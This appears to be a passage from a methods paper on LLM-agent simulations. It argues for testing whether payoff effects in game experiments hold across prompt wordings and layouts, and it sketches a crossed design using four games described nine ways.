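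This could restore the contrast between objective and environment for the results that pass. Let Y(G, d) be the average outcome when agents play game G as described by text d. The effect of changing the payoffs from G₀ to G₁ is then

effect(d) = Y(G₁, d) − Y(G₀, d)

If this effect is about the same for every reasonable description, a researcher can credit it to the payoffs, even if Y itself varies with the description. Suppose that a larger reward for mutual cooperation raises cooperation from 70% to 90% with prose and from 20% to 40% with bullets. The level depends heavily on the format, but the larger reward adds 20 points either way. The persona experiment shows that levels depend on wording, but the payoffs never changed, so it can't show whether their effect also depends on wording.

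The procedure depends on a judgement about which changes are meaningful. Ye and colleagues class the length of the feed as an implementation choice, although they also cite exposure to posts as one of the main mechanisms behind echo chambers. Another researcher could reasonably class feed length as part of the phenomenon and reach a different verdict on the same result.

A result can also survive a change of wording because the agents were told to produce it. Agents told to show confirmation bias, as in one of the studies that Zhou and colleagues reran, would probably show it whether the instruction came in prose, bullets or a table.

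Combining the two game studies would test the effect of payoffs directly. An experimenter could write Lorè and Heydari's four games in three layouts and three wordings, after correcting the misleading description of risk. Running each of the 36 combinations 30 times would take 1,080 runs of ten rounds, or 21,600 short replies from each model. If the four games rank the same way in all nine descriptions, the payoffs have an effect that does not depend on how they are described.
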